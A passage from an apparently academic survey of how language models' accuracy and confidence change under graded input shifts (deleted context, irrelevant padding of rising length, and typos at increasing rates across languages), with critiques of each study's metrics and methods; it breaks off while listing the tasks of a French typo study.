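van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, did remove context in steps. He took 400 passages from SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers appear word for word in an accompanying text, with one question for each. He then cut each passage from the end, at five levels from the full text to nothing. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered every question ten times at each level.

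Van Buuren derived two measures of certainty from the ten answers. Confidence is the share of the most common answer. *Entropy* measures how widely the answers spread:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the fraction of answers that are $k$. If all answers agree, confidence is 1 and entropy is 0. If two of five answers agree and the other three all differ, confidence is 0.4 and entropy is 1.33.

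Accuracy fell at every step, but confidence fell much more slowly. The contrast was greatest in a subset of 148 questions that depend heavily on the passage, where accuracy dropped to 0.05 without any text while confidence was still 0.52. Entropy rose as accuracy fell, and van Buuren recommends entropy as the better signal of missing information.

The subset can't support that recommendation on its own, because he selected its questions partly by entropy. A question qualified only if its entropy was near zero with the full passage and at least 0.5 without it, which fixed the two ends of the entropy curve in advance. The rule also excluded every question on which nine or ten of the ten answers agreed without the passage. In the full sample, entropy predicted accuracy only somewhat better than confidence did, explaining at most 5.7 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy.

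Neither measure can detect when a model is consistently wrong. When GPT-4o mini was asked what AFC stands for without seeing the passage, it kept naming the Asian Football Confederation or something close to it, but the passage was about the American Football Conference. About 10% of the questions were of this kind. On these questions, confidence is close to 1 and entropy is close to 0, as they are for facts the model has memorized.

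The smooth curves also don't show what happens to individual questions. The sentence with the answer can sit anywhere in a passage, so the cuts may remove it at the first step or only at the last. If these sentences are spread evenly, removing a quarter of the text removes the answer to about a quarter of the questions. Average accuracy will then decline steadily, even if each question goes from easy to hopeless in one step. SQuAD records where each answer is, so one could plot the questions that still have their answer separately from those that have lost it. A well-calibrated model should stay confident on the remaining answerable questions at every level, and its confidence on the others should drop as soon as the answer is removed.

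A few other recent studies vary the amount of missing information, though none deletes parts of a user's context and scores the answers in this way. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) withholds or disguises information about molecules over six levels for Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. On one dataset, hiding the name of the predicted property improved the results, so the levels don't form a simple order from easy to hard. The smaller differences are unreliable because each setting was run only twice. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models had to say which lines were missing from poems, number sequences and code changes, and they did worse when fewer lines were missing. A mild deletion may therefore be the hardest for a model to notice, even though it does the least damage to the content.

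*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests how hiding a model's own reasoning about pictures, rather than a user's context, affects its stated confidence. It hides 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the reasoning before the model states its confidence, and each level also hides everything hidden at the level below. The hidden words keep their places in the sequence, so length can't explain any of the effect. Stated confidence rose in every model tested when all of the reasoning was hidden.

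## Adding irrelevant text of increasing length

Adding irrelevant text, unlike deleting context, cannot remove a fact that the question depends on, so the correct answer stays the same however long the added text is. The degree of shift is the length of that text, which testers measure in tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads). Such text is often present in practice. For example, a programming assistant may have to read long files and error logs before it changes one line.

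In early experiments, accuracy fell steeply as the irrelevant text got longer. The average accuracy of newer models often hardly changes, but Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found in *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) that gains on some questions can hide losses on others.

### Length as a degree of shift

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts, such as who is younger than whom. They placed the facts among irrelevant paragraphs to make inputs of about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and used the same questions at every length. Averaged over five models, including GPT-4, accuracy fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing gives 50%, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. Accuracy also fell when the padding consisted only of copies of the two key paragraphs, so the irrelevance of the added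 text can't fully explain the drop.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length by making the filler less and less distracting. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the facts and the question, using first essays and then blank spaces. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not read it, but kept the facts and the question thousands of tokens apart. With masked filler, a small Llama 3 model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, dropped from 62.8% by 11 points at 3,750 tokens and 21 points at 30,000. Larger commercial models, which they tested with blank spaces, mostly lost less. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points at every length from 7,500 tokens up, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9 points.

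Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that masking isolates the effect of length. Liu tested small open models on recalling a four-digit code from a long text. With 32,000 tokens of random words or numbers as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell almost not at all when the model could read the filler, but fell about 46 points when the same kind of filler was masked. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which did not occur in the model's training. Blank spaces also lowered accuracy much more than neutral text did. At 4,096 tokens, the same model scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler, 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with blanks.

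Liu concludes that retrieval fails because other statements compete for the model's attention. When the filler consisted of more sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But most of the loss came from sentences that gave the same object a second code. If a text gives two codes for the river and doesn't show which is right, choosing the "wrong" one is hardly a mistake. Without such contradictions, accuracy was at least 97% in texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The experiments therefore support the claim about competition less well than the claim that extra length does little to reduce accuracy in looking up one fact, at least in these small models.

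### Meaningless words before benchmark questions

Zhang and colleagues used text that could neither help with a question nor contradict it. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and discarded any string that occurs in English more than very rarely. From this vocabulary they drew ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each and placed them before questions from four benchmarks:

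- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU;
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions with multiple choice;
- Humanity's Last Exam, very difficult questions from many fields;
- SimpleQA, short factual questions.

They sampled 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the other benchmarks. Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten contexts, so both conditions have 20 trials for each question. They switched off the models' reasoning, or set it to the lowest level for models that could not answer without it. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the responses.

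The repetition is necessary because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly without added text, and $s_{ij}$ the same probability with context $j$. The change on question $i$, averaged over the $M = 10$ contexts, is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

A complete prediction flip from right to wrong gives a $\Delta_i$ of $-1$, and a partial one gives a smaller loss. *Instability* is the mean absolute change over all $N$ questions, so gains and losses no longer cancel:

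$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

*Worst-tail degradation* is the mean loss in the worst-hit $K$ per cent of questions. Zhang and colleagues use 10%. If $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the largest loss, $\Delta_{(2)}$ the next largest and so on, and $m$ is the number of questions in the tail, then

$$\text{worst-tail degradation} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}$$

Here is an invented test with five questions:

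| Question | Correct without added text | Correct with added text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 50% | −40 |
| C | 60% | 90% | +30 |
| D | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Accuracy is 54% in both conditions, so the average change is zero. Instability is $(0 + 40 + 30 + 10 + 0)/5 = 16$ points. The worst 20% is question B alone, so the worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

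Chance alone makes both measures positive. If a model has a 50% probability of answering a question correctly in both conditions, two sets of 20 trials will differ by about 13 points on average. Picking the worst tenth of the questions also favors those whose accuracy fell by chance. To estimate this effect, Zhang and colleagues drew simulated "with" and "without" trials from the same real context-free responses, so any difference between them was due to chance. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average result from the measured value. For example, the correction reduces GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 20.6 points to 10.0.

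As a check, they picked the worst questions using half of the trials and measured the loss on the other half. Luck in the first half can't carry over to the second, so this avoids the bias. The loss measured this way is higher than the corrected value in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, including 12.0 for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro. The main figures are therefore more likely to understate the losses than to exaggerate them.

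### Small average changes and large losses

In 27 of the 32 combinations, average accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points. The table shows a selection, including two of the five exceptions. Accuracy is in per cent, and all other values after the second column are in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, no added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
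| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

GPT-4.1 has exactly the same average accuracy on MMLU-Pro with and without the pseudo-words, but it loses almost 20 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have similar accuracies without the pseudo-words, and their average changes differ by only 2.4 points, but GPT-5.4 loses more than twice as much as GPT-5.5 on its worst-hit tenth. Before the noise correction, the questions on which GPT-5.4 does worse lower its average accuracy by about 4.4 points, and those on which it does better raise it by 2.3.

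Mistral-Large-3 has the largest loss in the study, on the worst tenth of GPQA questions. In the check with separate halves, the loss is 61.7 points (95% confidence interval 40.0 to 74.8), which is more than half of its accuracy if it started near 100% on those questions. This is also one of the least certain results, because a tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gains 8.5 points on average from meaningless text but loses 21.5 points on its worst questions.

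In one example, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to calculate 22 / 2 + 9, with and without added pseudo-words. Both times, it first chose the wrong option, 19. It corrected itself without the pseudo-words, after working out 20 in its explanation, but with them it calculated 11 + 9 as 19 and kept the wrong option. GPT-5.5 labelled 62% of the errors that the added text introduced on strongly affected MMLU-Pro questions as calculation errors of this kind.

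The affected questions differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' per-question changes is 0.00 on average. Two models' lists of the 50 worst-hit questions share about eight questions, compared with five expected by chance. Noise can't explain the disagreement, because a model's changes in one half of the trials correlate at 0.73 on average with its changes in the other half. A tester therefore can't use one set of fragile questions for every model.

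Ambiguous wording doesn't identify the fragile questions either. The model's own uncertainty, measured by how much its answers vary without added text, is a better sign. When uncertainty and the change caused by irrelevant text are measured in separate trials, uncertainty has a modest correlation of 0.21 with the size of the change, but almost none with its direction. Asking the same question several times could therefore show that an answer is likely to be unstable, but not whether irrelevant text will make it better or worse.

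### From 10 to 10,000 tokens

Zhang and colleagues varied the degree of shift by testing GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro with contexts of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Ten tokens, or about three pseudo-words, were enough to cause measurable instability and losses in the worst tail. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Since each step multiplies the length by ten, even GPT-5.4's steady rise means that an extra token does much less damage in a long context than in a short one.

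The length of the added text also affects which questions change. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens correlate at 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only at 0.08 with those at 10,000. For GPT-5.5, the two correlations are 0.54 and 0.24. GPT-5.4's near-zero correlation doesn't fit a simple picture of robustness in which every question has a breaking point and longer text pushes more questions past theirs. In that picture, the questions hurt at 10 tokens would also be hurt at 10,000, so the two sets of changes should be clearly correlated.

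The choice of lengths to test matters because a model can answer a question correctly after 10,000 tokens of nonsense and get it wrong after three meaningless words. A test at only the greatest length would miss that error. A curve of average accuracy would also miss it if accuracy on another question rose by the same amount.

The same caution applies to flat averages in other experiments. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested how models handle many items in one prompt. Adding irrelevant text more than doubled the average item length, from 136 to 326 tokens, but did not substantially change the success rate. This is good evidence that the extra length was not what made the task hard, but it doesn't show how many individual answers changed. A length series should therefore report gains and losses separately at each degree, with enough repeated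 trials to tell them from noise.

### More reasoning and more natural text

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. Raising reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability and worst-tail degradation and almost closed the gap to GPT-5.5. It also raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 81.2% to 87.9%, using an average of only about 130 reasoning tokens. Raising effort from medium to high did not lower worst-tail degradation for either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost none of the calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

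Asking GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, to think step by step had a similar effect. Its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. The smaller improvement on SimpleQA is plausible, since writing out steps helps more with a calculation than with a fact the model doesn't reliably recall.

Irrelevant text can also change how much a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models produced significantly different numbers of reasoning tokens for the same problems in different contexts, although Qwen3-32B generated only a brief dismissal of the irrelevant text. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the pseudo-words shortened the high-effort reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by a fifth, from 2,041 to 1,631 tokens, and lengthened that of GPT-5.4 by 10%. Average accuracy changed by less than half a point for both models.

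Users are unlikely to put 10,000 tokens of random-letter pseudo-words before a question, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with three other kinds of text: random real tokens, random web pages, and a chat history in which the model answers 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All three caused instability, and the chat history, which is the closest to ordinary use, caused the most. The pseudo-words had the highest worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so they are not consistently harsher or milder than natural text.

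On MMLU-Pro, the changes under different kinds of text have an average correlation of 0.37. For GPT-5.4, this is much higher than the correlation of 0.08 between the changes under 10 and 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words. Which questions change seems to depend more on the length of the text than on whether it means anything. However, the chat histories and web pages may occasionally contain something relevant by chance.

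Training a model to be a better assistant can make it less stable. In a separate test with 1,000 tokens of context, Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the chat versions made from them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored about the same on MMLU in both versions (72.5% and 73.8%), but its worst-tail degradation rose from 13.7 points in the base version to 21.3 in the chat version. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, degradation rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. The Gemma result is harder to interpret because accuracy also rose by 20 points, so the chat version had more correct answers to lose.

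### Where the two measures mislead

A low score on either measure can reflect low accuracy. GPT-4.1 gets 3.8% of Humanity's Last Exam right without added text. Even if it then got all of these questions wrong, the average drop over the worst tenth of the questions would be only 38 points. Its worst-tail degradation of 5.4 points on this benchmark therefore can't be compared directly with its 19.7 points on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues point out that one has to read both measures together with the baseline accuracy.

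Both measures also miss changes that cancel out across contexts. Each $\Delta_i$ is an average over ten contexts, so if five of them raise the probability of a correct answer by 30 percentage points and five lower it by 30, the question counts as perfectly stable. A user sees only one context at a time and would notice the difference. Measuring the effect of each context would take many more than two trials per context.

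Irrelevant text may shift answers more in one direction than the other. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions about pictures and found that irrelevant text generally lowered accuracy and, in most settings, made "yes" answers rarer. Levy and colleagues similarly found that their models favoured "false" more as the input grew. If half of the correct answers are "no", a shift towards "no" corrects some answers to those questions but introduces errors on the "yes" questions, so average accuracy will still understate how many answers changed. Counting the changes separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would reveal the shift.

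## Spelling errors at rising rates in several languages

Spelling errors damage the words of a question, unlike added irrelevant text. The degree of shift is the *typo rate*, the number of errors per word. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) raised this rate in steps for twelve languages and concluded that typos consistently make language models perform worse. Other researchers describe large models as robust to noisy spelling. The two groups added different amounts of noise and measured different things, so their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

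### Generating errors from a keyboard layout

Zhao and colleagues wrote a program, MulTypo, that imitates slips on a physical keyboard. For a text of $n$ words and a typo rate $\tau$ between 0 and 1, it makes $\tau n$ errors, rounded to the nearest whole number. It makes each error as follows:

1. Choose a word $w$ with a probability proportional to $\sqrt{|w|}$, where $|w|$ is its length. A nine-letter word is therefore 1.5 times as likely a target as a four-letter word.
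2. Choose a position in the word. Never choose the first letter, and favour later letters over earlier ones, because people rarely mistype the start of a word.
3. Replace, delete or swap a letter, with a probability of 28.25% each, or insert one, with a probability of 15.25%.
4. Halve the word's weight, so that the next error will probably hit a different word.

A replacement changes a letter to the one directly to its left or right on the keyboard, so on an English keyboard "k" becomes "j" or "l". An insertion adds a letter from a neighbouring key after the correct letter. The program swaps two adjacent letters only if a touch typist types them with different hands. It skips numbers, whether in digits or in words, because an error there could change the correct answer.

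Here is an invented sentence with errors that follow these rules:

| Typo rate | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 0% | The baker sold 12 loaves before the market opened yesterday. |
| 10% | The baker sold 12 loaves before the market opened yesterdya. |
| 70% | The bakewr sold 12 loavs befroe the marlet openrd yestrdya. |

The last version has seven errors but only six misspelled words, since "yesterday" contains two. A rate of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the words are wrong. The sentence has 50 letters and digits, so the two rates correspond to about 2 and 14 errors per 100 characters. At a rate of 10%, a text of four words or fewer gets no errors.

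MulTypo adds errors one at a time, so a tester could produce nested edits by adding more errors to the 10% version. Zhao and colleagues don't report doing this.

### Scores at 10%, 40% and 70%

They tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. Half were base models and half were versions with further training to follow instructions. The models had five tasks:

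- XNLI: decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither;
- Belebele: answer four-option questions about a passage;
- MMMLU: answer the academic questions of MMLU in several languages;
- MGSM: solve school mathematics problems step by step;
- FLORES-200: translate sentences from and into English.

The errors appeared in the test items and in three worked examples before each item, but not in the instructions or the answers to the examples.

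Scores fell on every task as the typo rate rose. Averaged over languages, the instruction-tuned Qwen models dropped from just above 50 to about 45 on Belebele at a typo rate of 10%. On MGSM, they dropped from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at 70%. On XNLI, their scores hardly changed at 10%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning tasks are more fragile than classification. A test of Qwen on harder competition problems also showed a general decline, but it used only 60 problems per language, so each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points.

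They report exact scores for one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, in English, German, French and Hindi.

| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 33 |
| Belebele | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 25 |
| MMMLU | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 25 |
| MGSM | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | near 0 |
| FLORES-200 | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | – |

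The results show no sign of a threshold beyond which the model's performance collapses, though three error rates are too few to rule out a sudden drop between them. On XNLI and MMMLU, raising the rate from 10% to 40% lowers performance about as much as raising it from 40% to 70%. On the other tasks, the first increase lowers performance much more than the second. In the synonym series of Lee and colleagues, by contrast, performance fell slowly at first and more steeply in the middle.

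The table also weakens the claim that XNLI is a robust task. Gemma's score falls by 12.6 points on XNLI and 14.7 on Belebele, but at 10% typos it is only 22.5 points above guessing on XNLI, compared with 51.6 on Belebele. It loses 56% of that advantage on XNLI and 29% on Belebele. For this model, XNLI is therefore the more robust task if the loss is measured in points, but the less robust if it is measured as a share of the advantage over guessing.

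Some of the decline on MGSM may come from truncated solutions rather than misread questions. The models could write at most 200 tokens per solution, so if typos make the solutions longer, more of them will hit the limit before reaching the answer.

### Differences between languages and model sizes

The next table shows what share of its clean score each model family lost at a typo rate of 10%, averaged over the tasks available in each language. A negative value is a gain.

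| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages that use the Latin script and have plenty of training data, and that English is consistently among the most robust. The results for Gemma and OLMo fit this conclusion, but Qwen's performance drops more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic.

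The averages also cover different tasks. Greek has no mathematics problems in this test and Bengali has no XNLI, so part of the gap between them may come from the tasks. Translation partly avoids this problem because the task stays the same. Typos did more damage when the model translated misspelt sentences from another language into English than in the opposite direction.

The method doesn't extend to Chinese or Japanese, where people usually type sounds and software converts them into characters. A typical mistake is to accept the wrong characters for the right sound. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), these homophone errors lowered average accuracy by only 0.004 from 0.609, even though they can greatly change a sentence's literal meaning.

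For model size, Zhao and colleagues also report relative losses at 10%. Converting them into points changes the picture.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo 2 | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

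Larger Gemma and OLMo models lost a smaller share of their score to spelling errors, mainly because they scored higher on clean text. The largest model lost about as many points as the smallest in both families, and more in Qwen, though small models had fewer points to lose. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the losses. Adding more worked examples had the same effect for Gemma and Qwen.

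### Errors in items the model had answered correctly

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, set the number of errors rather than a rate per word. They gave ten models a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". For each model, they kept the 5,000 correctly answered items (1,000 for Llama models) for which the model's probability of the right word was highest. They then inserted a random letter or digit into each of the 1 to 16 most important tokens in the definition. With two errors, the example becomes "a youneg s5wan".

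Every model started at an accuracy of 1.00. After one error, the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 0.69 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 0.86. The other eight scored between 0.90 and 0.96. Larger models also kept more of their accuracy as the number of errors rose towards 16, a number Tsuji and colleagues call unrealistically high.

Selecting the items could make models look either more or less fragile than they are. Accuracy can only fall from 1.00, so the test misses cases where a spelling error turns a wrong answer into a right one, which would offset some of the losses in an ordinary test. But the models were unusually confident about the selected items, and confident answers are probably harder to disturb. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text changes a model's answers more when the model is uncertain. Each model also has its own set of items,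 which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

Tsuji and colleagues also looked for the neurons, the individual units of the network, that respond most strongly to errors. Switching off the top 0.5% lowered the small Gemma model's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.73 on items with one error and from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean items. The model apparently uses some of the same neurons to repair misspelt words and to read ordinary text.

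### Why some researchers call large models robust

In *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) reach the most favourable conclusion, that generative models are quite robust to common noise. They applied one to five kinds of alteration to texts in sequence, including keyboard errors, deleted words and synonyms. They then turned the clean and altered texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model, and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They did not measure whether models answered questions correctly.

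On a collection of learners' essays, the similarity for OpenAI's embedding model fell only from 0.98 after one alteration to 0.91 after five. BERT did equally well. For Llama 3, the only one of the three that was clearly a text generator, similarity fell from 0.50 to 0.32. Singh and colleagues suspect that Llama does badly on short texts, and its results improved when they joined up to ten sentences.

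The noise was also milder than five alterations suggests. Singh and colleagues discarded every text whose word overlap with the original fell below 0.7. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in both versions together. If typos turn $k$ of $n$ different words into new strings, the overlap is

$$\frac{n-k}{n+k}$$

and it stays at 0.7 or above only if $k$ is at most about 18% of $n$. In a sentence of ten different words, only one can be misspelt. The filter thus removes most of the texts that a rate of 40% or 70% would produce.

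High similarity isn't always a good sign either, because some alterations replace words with their opposites, which should change how a model interprets the text. Singh and colleagues also give no similarity for unrelated texts, so it is unclear how good 0.91 is. Their results on error correction are stronger evidence of robustness. Annotators preferred GPT-4's corrections of learners' sentences to human corrections in 73% of cases on one dataset and 68% on another.

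Large models can sometimes handle extreme noise. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, report that many models keep "notable performance" even when nearly every word has its letters shuffled. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) similarly found that GPT-4 could reconstruct scrambled text almost perfectly. These findings are compatible with a substantial loss of accuracy. A model that falls from 80% to 65% still does far better than guessing, and researchers may disagree about whether it is robust.

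The remaining disagreement is partly due to differences in task. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 70 billion parameters lost 13 points on school mathematics when letters were out of order, but stayed stable on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Automatic scoring can also exaggerate the damage. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that errors in the prompt often left the translation as good as before but made the model follow instructions less well, so the scoring program had trouble extracting a translation that a person could have found.

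Newer models seem to lose less accuracy from a single error, though no experiment here compares older and newer models on the same items. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) tested BERT and three similar models after fine-tuning them on clean text. When BERT sorted short questions by type, one character edit lowered its score by 15.8 points on average, and up to four edits lowered it by 18.3. People found 94% of a sample of mildly altered texts understandable, so unreadable text can't account for most of this loss. Most of the models in Tsuji and colleagues' test lost 10 points or less after one error, even though the error was in the most important token.

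Spelling errors still affect newer models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports that keyboard errors at a severity of 0.1 lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points in its reasoning mode, 1.6 times as much as with reasoning switched off. More reasoning had made the same model more stable against irrelevant text, so reasoning doesn't protect a model equally against every kind of shift.

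### How realistic the high rates are

*Parallel Spell-Checking Algorithm Based on Yahoo! N-Grams Dataset* (2012) cites older estimates of 1% to 3% for spelling errors in typewritten text, presumably counted per word. Careless writers make more errors. *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (2026) counted 69,254 writing errors in 113,850 past sentences by a selected group of users, or about 0.6 per sentence. Even if those sentences averaged only ten words, the rate would be about 6%. MulTypo's lowest rate of 10% is already high, and its 40% and 70% rates are stress tests.

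Text at the upper error rates may also be hard for people to read. *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020) shows a sentence with errors in 15% of its characters, close to the 14% in the bakery example, in which "bold flavor" becomes "bolg fladvor". The paper calls such text very hard to understand even for a human. MulTypo's text is probably somewhat easier to read because it preserves first letters. But Zhao and colleagues did not have people do the tasks at each rate, so we can't tell how much of the models' drop in performance a careful reader would share.

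At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10 of 15 sentences from MulTypo and 4.8 of 15 from a simpler program that made the same kinds of edit without regard to keyboard layout. MulTypo did significantly better in all twelve languages except Arabic. Ratings fell as the error rate rose, so errors at 70% looked less natural even though the program made each one in the same way.

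Wikipedia stores every revision of its articles, which makes it a source of real spelling errors. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected pairs of words that differed by one letter before and after a revision. They compiled these into WikiTypo, a dictionary of errors in six languages, and used it to replace words in test sentences. Nine models with up to 13 billion parameters lost 2.3 to 4.3 points on average over three tasks. For one task, recognising names, the errors came from a keyboard simulator because WikiTypo contained few names.

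WikiTypo's errors are realistic in form but unrealistically frequent, affecting 8% to 15% of the words in the test sets. Some entries are not typos. One French example changes "veux" to "veut", a different form of the same verb, and a Hindi one replaces the word for "and" with an unrelated word. The collection also misses a common kind of typo, swapped letters such as "hte" for "the", because its distance measure counts a swap as two changes.

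English was the least robust language in this test, almost the reverse of Zhao and colleagues' result. On XNLI, 14% of the English words were misspelled but only 9% of the Hindi ones, and the English test set had nearly twice as many misspelled verbs as the German, French or Spanish one. A fair comparison would need the same number of errors, in the same kinds of words, in each language.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods by inserting WikiTypo errors at their own three rates. They report that MulTypo generally does an amount of damage between that of WikiTypo and that of the simpler program, and they take this as support for its realism. In their results, however, Gemma scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of 15 combinations of task and rate. On MGSM at the 70% rate, it scored 38.8 with MulTypo, 16.4 with WikiTypo and 12.0 with the simpler program. WikiTypo's changes of meaning probably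 explain part of the gap, and MulTypo's protection of numbers and first letters may also contribute. MulTypo's errors are therefore relatively mild at a given rate, which partly offsets the unrealistically high rates.

All of these tests leave out other features of real writing. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) objects that researchers mostly choose edits to probe a model, not to reproduce what users do. For example, people who write in a second language often produce unusual grammar along with typos. When *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) combined such English with MulTypo's errors, models' performance fell more than with either alone, but the drop was not simply the sum of the two separate drops.

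Typo rates above 10% can still reveal differences between models. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put an error in every fourth, third and second word of legal questions, and accuracy fell by different amounts in three models. Its preliminary results suggest that typos may change which model ranks first. For everyday use, the most informative rates would be 1%, 2% and 5%, but Zhao and colleagues' series has nothing between clean text and 10%.

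## French text with two nested levels of error

Zhao and colleagues measured how typos affect models' scores, but not how they affect confidence. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues measured both, using French questions with errors in only 2.5% to 10% of the words.

### Three kinds of error in seven tasks

Yu and colleagues chose three errors that French speakers make in everyday writing: leaving out apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), leaving out accents ("ecole" for "école") and hitting a neighbouring key on a French AZERTY keyboard. Each original question has a low-error and a high-error version, and the three texts form a *triplet*. The edits are nested, so the high-error version keeps the edits in the low-error version and alters at least one more word.

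| Error | Original words | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing apostrophes | d'un, l'étui | dun, l'étui | dun, létui |
| Missing accents | divisé, divisé, résultant | divise, divisé, resultant | divise, divise, resultant |
| Keyboard typos | tous, cosets, sous-groupe | tous, cosets, sous-groume | touq, cosfts, sous-groume |

The low version has apostrophe errors in 2.5% of the words, accent errors in 5% and typos in 5%, and the high version doubles these rates. The rate is lower for apostrophes because fewer French words contain them. A 40-word question would have one missing apostrophe and two typos in the low version, and two missing apostrophes and four typos in the high version.

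All seven tasks have a fixed set of options:

- rate how satisfied the writer of a product review is;
- decide whether one sentence follows from another;
- answer a question about a passage;
- solve a mathematics problem;
- choose the most plausible continuation of a text;
- choose the more moral of two actions;
- decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

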